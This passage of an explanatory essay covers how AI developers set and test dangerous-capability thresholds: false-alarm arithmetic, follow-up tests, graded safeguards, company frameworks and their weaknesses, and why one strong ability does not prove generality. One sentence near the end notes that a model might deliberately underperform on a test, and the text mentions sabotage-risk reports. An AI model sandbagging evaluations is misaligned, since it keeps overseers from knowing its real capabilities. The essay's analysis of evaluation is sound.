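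When few models are dangerous, most alarms will be false. Consider 100 models, of which 95 are safe and five are dangerous in one domain each. If the tests together wrongly flag 40 per cent of the safe models, and each test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models in its own domain, about 43 models will set off an alarm, and 38 of them will be safe.

### Follow-up tests, stricter thresholds and graded responses

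A developer can check each alarm with a second test. If that test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, only about two of the 95 safe models will fail both tests in any domain. About four of the five dangerous models will fail both, so the developer eliminates nearly all the false alarms but misses one dangerous model in five.

OpenAI uses this kind of two-stage process. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. If a model reaches that score, the company's Safety Advisory Group can accept that it has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack by human experts or a laboratory study. Because a follow-up takes time and the model may be in use while it happens, OpenAI plans to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision.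 OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and it confirmed the rating 25 days later.

Higher thresholds also reduce false alarms, but they miss more dangerous models. To cut the chance of at least one false alarm in ten tests from 40 to about 5 per cent, each test's false alarm rate has to fall from 5 to 0.5 per cent. Suppose the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves with the same spread, and dangerous models average three standard deviations higher. This change would then increase the share of dangerous models that each test misses from 9 to 34 per cent. That is a serious drawback if a missed danger could kill thousands of people. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones more clearly can reduce both kinds of mistake.

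Graded responses reduce the losses from each false alarm. By the formula above, a safeguard that costs a tenth as much and works equally well is worth having at a tenth of the probability. Google DeepMind (2025) says it already applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and before it reaches the public. During training, the model has no live internet access.

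Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the decision required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This intermediate response to unclear evidence seems sensible, since writing a report is much less burdensome than withholding a model.

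### What separate thresholds can miss

A list of dangerous abilities protects only against the dangers it covers. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm, measure the ability and show that the harm would be new. These conditions keep the list manageable, but they exclude harms that build up slowly and abilities that nobody yet knows how to test. Sotala's scenario in which people gradually hand over control to machines would be hard to include. OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities that need more research, including nuclear weapons and undermining safeguards, and the European code requires developers to look for unlisted risks. Both measures help, but neither guarantees that developers will identify a danger in time.

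Separate tests can also miss dangerous combinations of capabilities. Suppose the threshold is 70 in each of three domains. A model that scores 69 in all three stays below every threshold, although it may be more dangerous than a model that scores 71 in one domain and 10 in the others. A combination can also come from several systems, such as a language model that plans an attack and a specialist program that designs the weapon. It is better to test whole tasks, with the tools and other software an attacker would use, as AISI does for hacking with its simulated networks. Adding the scores together is not a good solution, because a low score in one domain could hide a serious danger in another.

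A high test score also may not lead to real-world harm. OpenAI's o3 outscored expert virologists on written questions, yet the trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI in real laboratory work. In the cost formula, p is the chance of harm, not the chance that a model crosses a threshold. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and a 4 per cent chance that crossing it would lead to severe harm, then p is 2 per cent. That still justifies the $1 billion of safeguards in the example. If the chance of harm after crossing were only 1 per cent, p would be 0.5 per cent and the safeguards would cost more than they were worth.

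A low score can also be misleading, because the model might deliberately do badly on the test or a later user might find a better way to draw out its abilities. OpenAI therefore treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do.

The companies also write and apply these rules themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises that framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Companies are most tempted to change a threshold when a valuable model is about to cross it. According to Constantin, OpenAI began rewriting its framework as Astra approached the Critical level, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to its thresholds for both AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can have good reasons, since OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, did not specify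 the safeguards a Critical model would need. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change improves the threshold or just suits the company.

OpenAI also allows itself to weaken its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. This may be reasonable when a released model already poses the same danger, but it makes OpenAI's response to a crossed threshold depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

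### Why one strong ability cannot justify every decision

A model can be dangerous because of a single capability, such as hacking, so one capability can be enough to raise an alarm. The same rule can be a terrible one for granting permission. One superhuman ability also doesn't show that a system has general intelligence, since chess programs have been superhuman at chess for decades without having it. Evidence of generality has to cover many abilities, including the weak ones.

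Replacing a whole occupation also requires breadth. A hospital pharmacist checks doses, notices when drugs interact, advises doctors and deals with worried patients. A system better than any pharmacist at spotting interactions could be very useful, but a hospital that replaced its pharmacists with it would have nobody to do the rest of the job.

Suppose a hospital tests an AI on each of an occupation's ten essential duties. The AI is unfit for all of them, but each test wrongly passes it 5 per cent of the time. The hospital would approve the AI 40 per cent of the time if one pass were enough, but almost never if it had to pass every test.

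If a hospital requires a pass on every duty, it will sometimes reject an AI that is fit for the job. An AI that is fit for all ten duties, with a 95 per cent chance of passing each test, would pass them all only 60 per cent of the time. After a wrongful rejection, the hospital would still have its pharmacists and could test the AI again. A hospital that wanted the AI only to check for drug interactions could ignore the other nine tests, as long as the pharmacists kept doing everything else.
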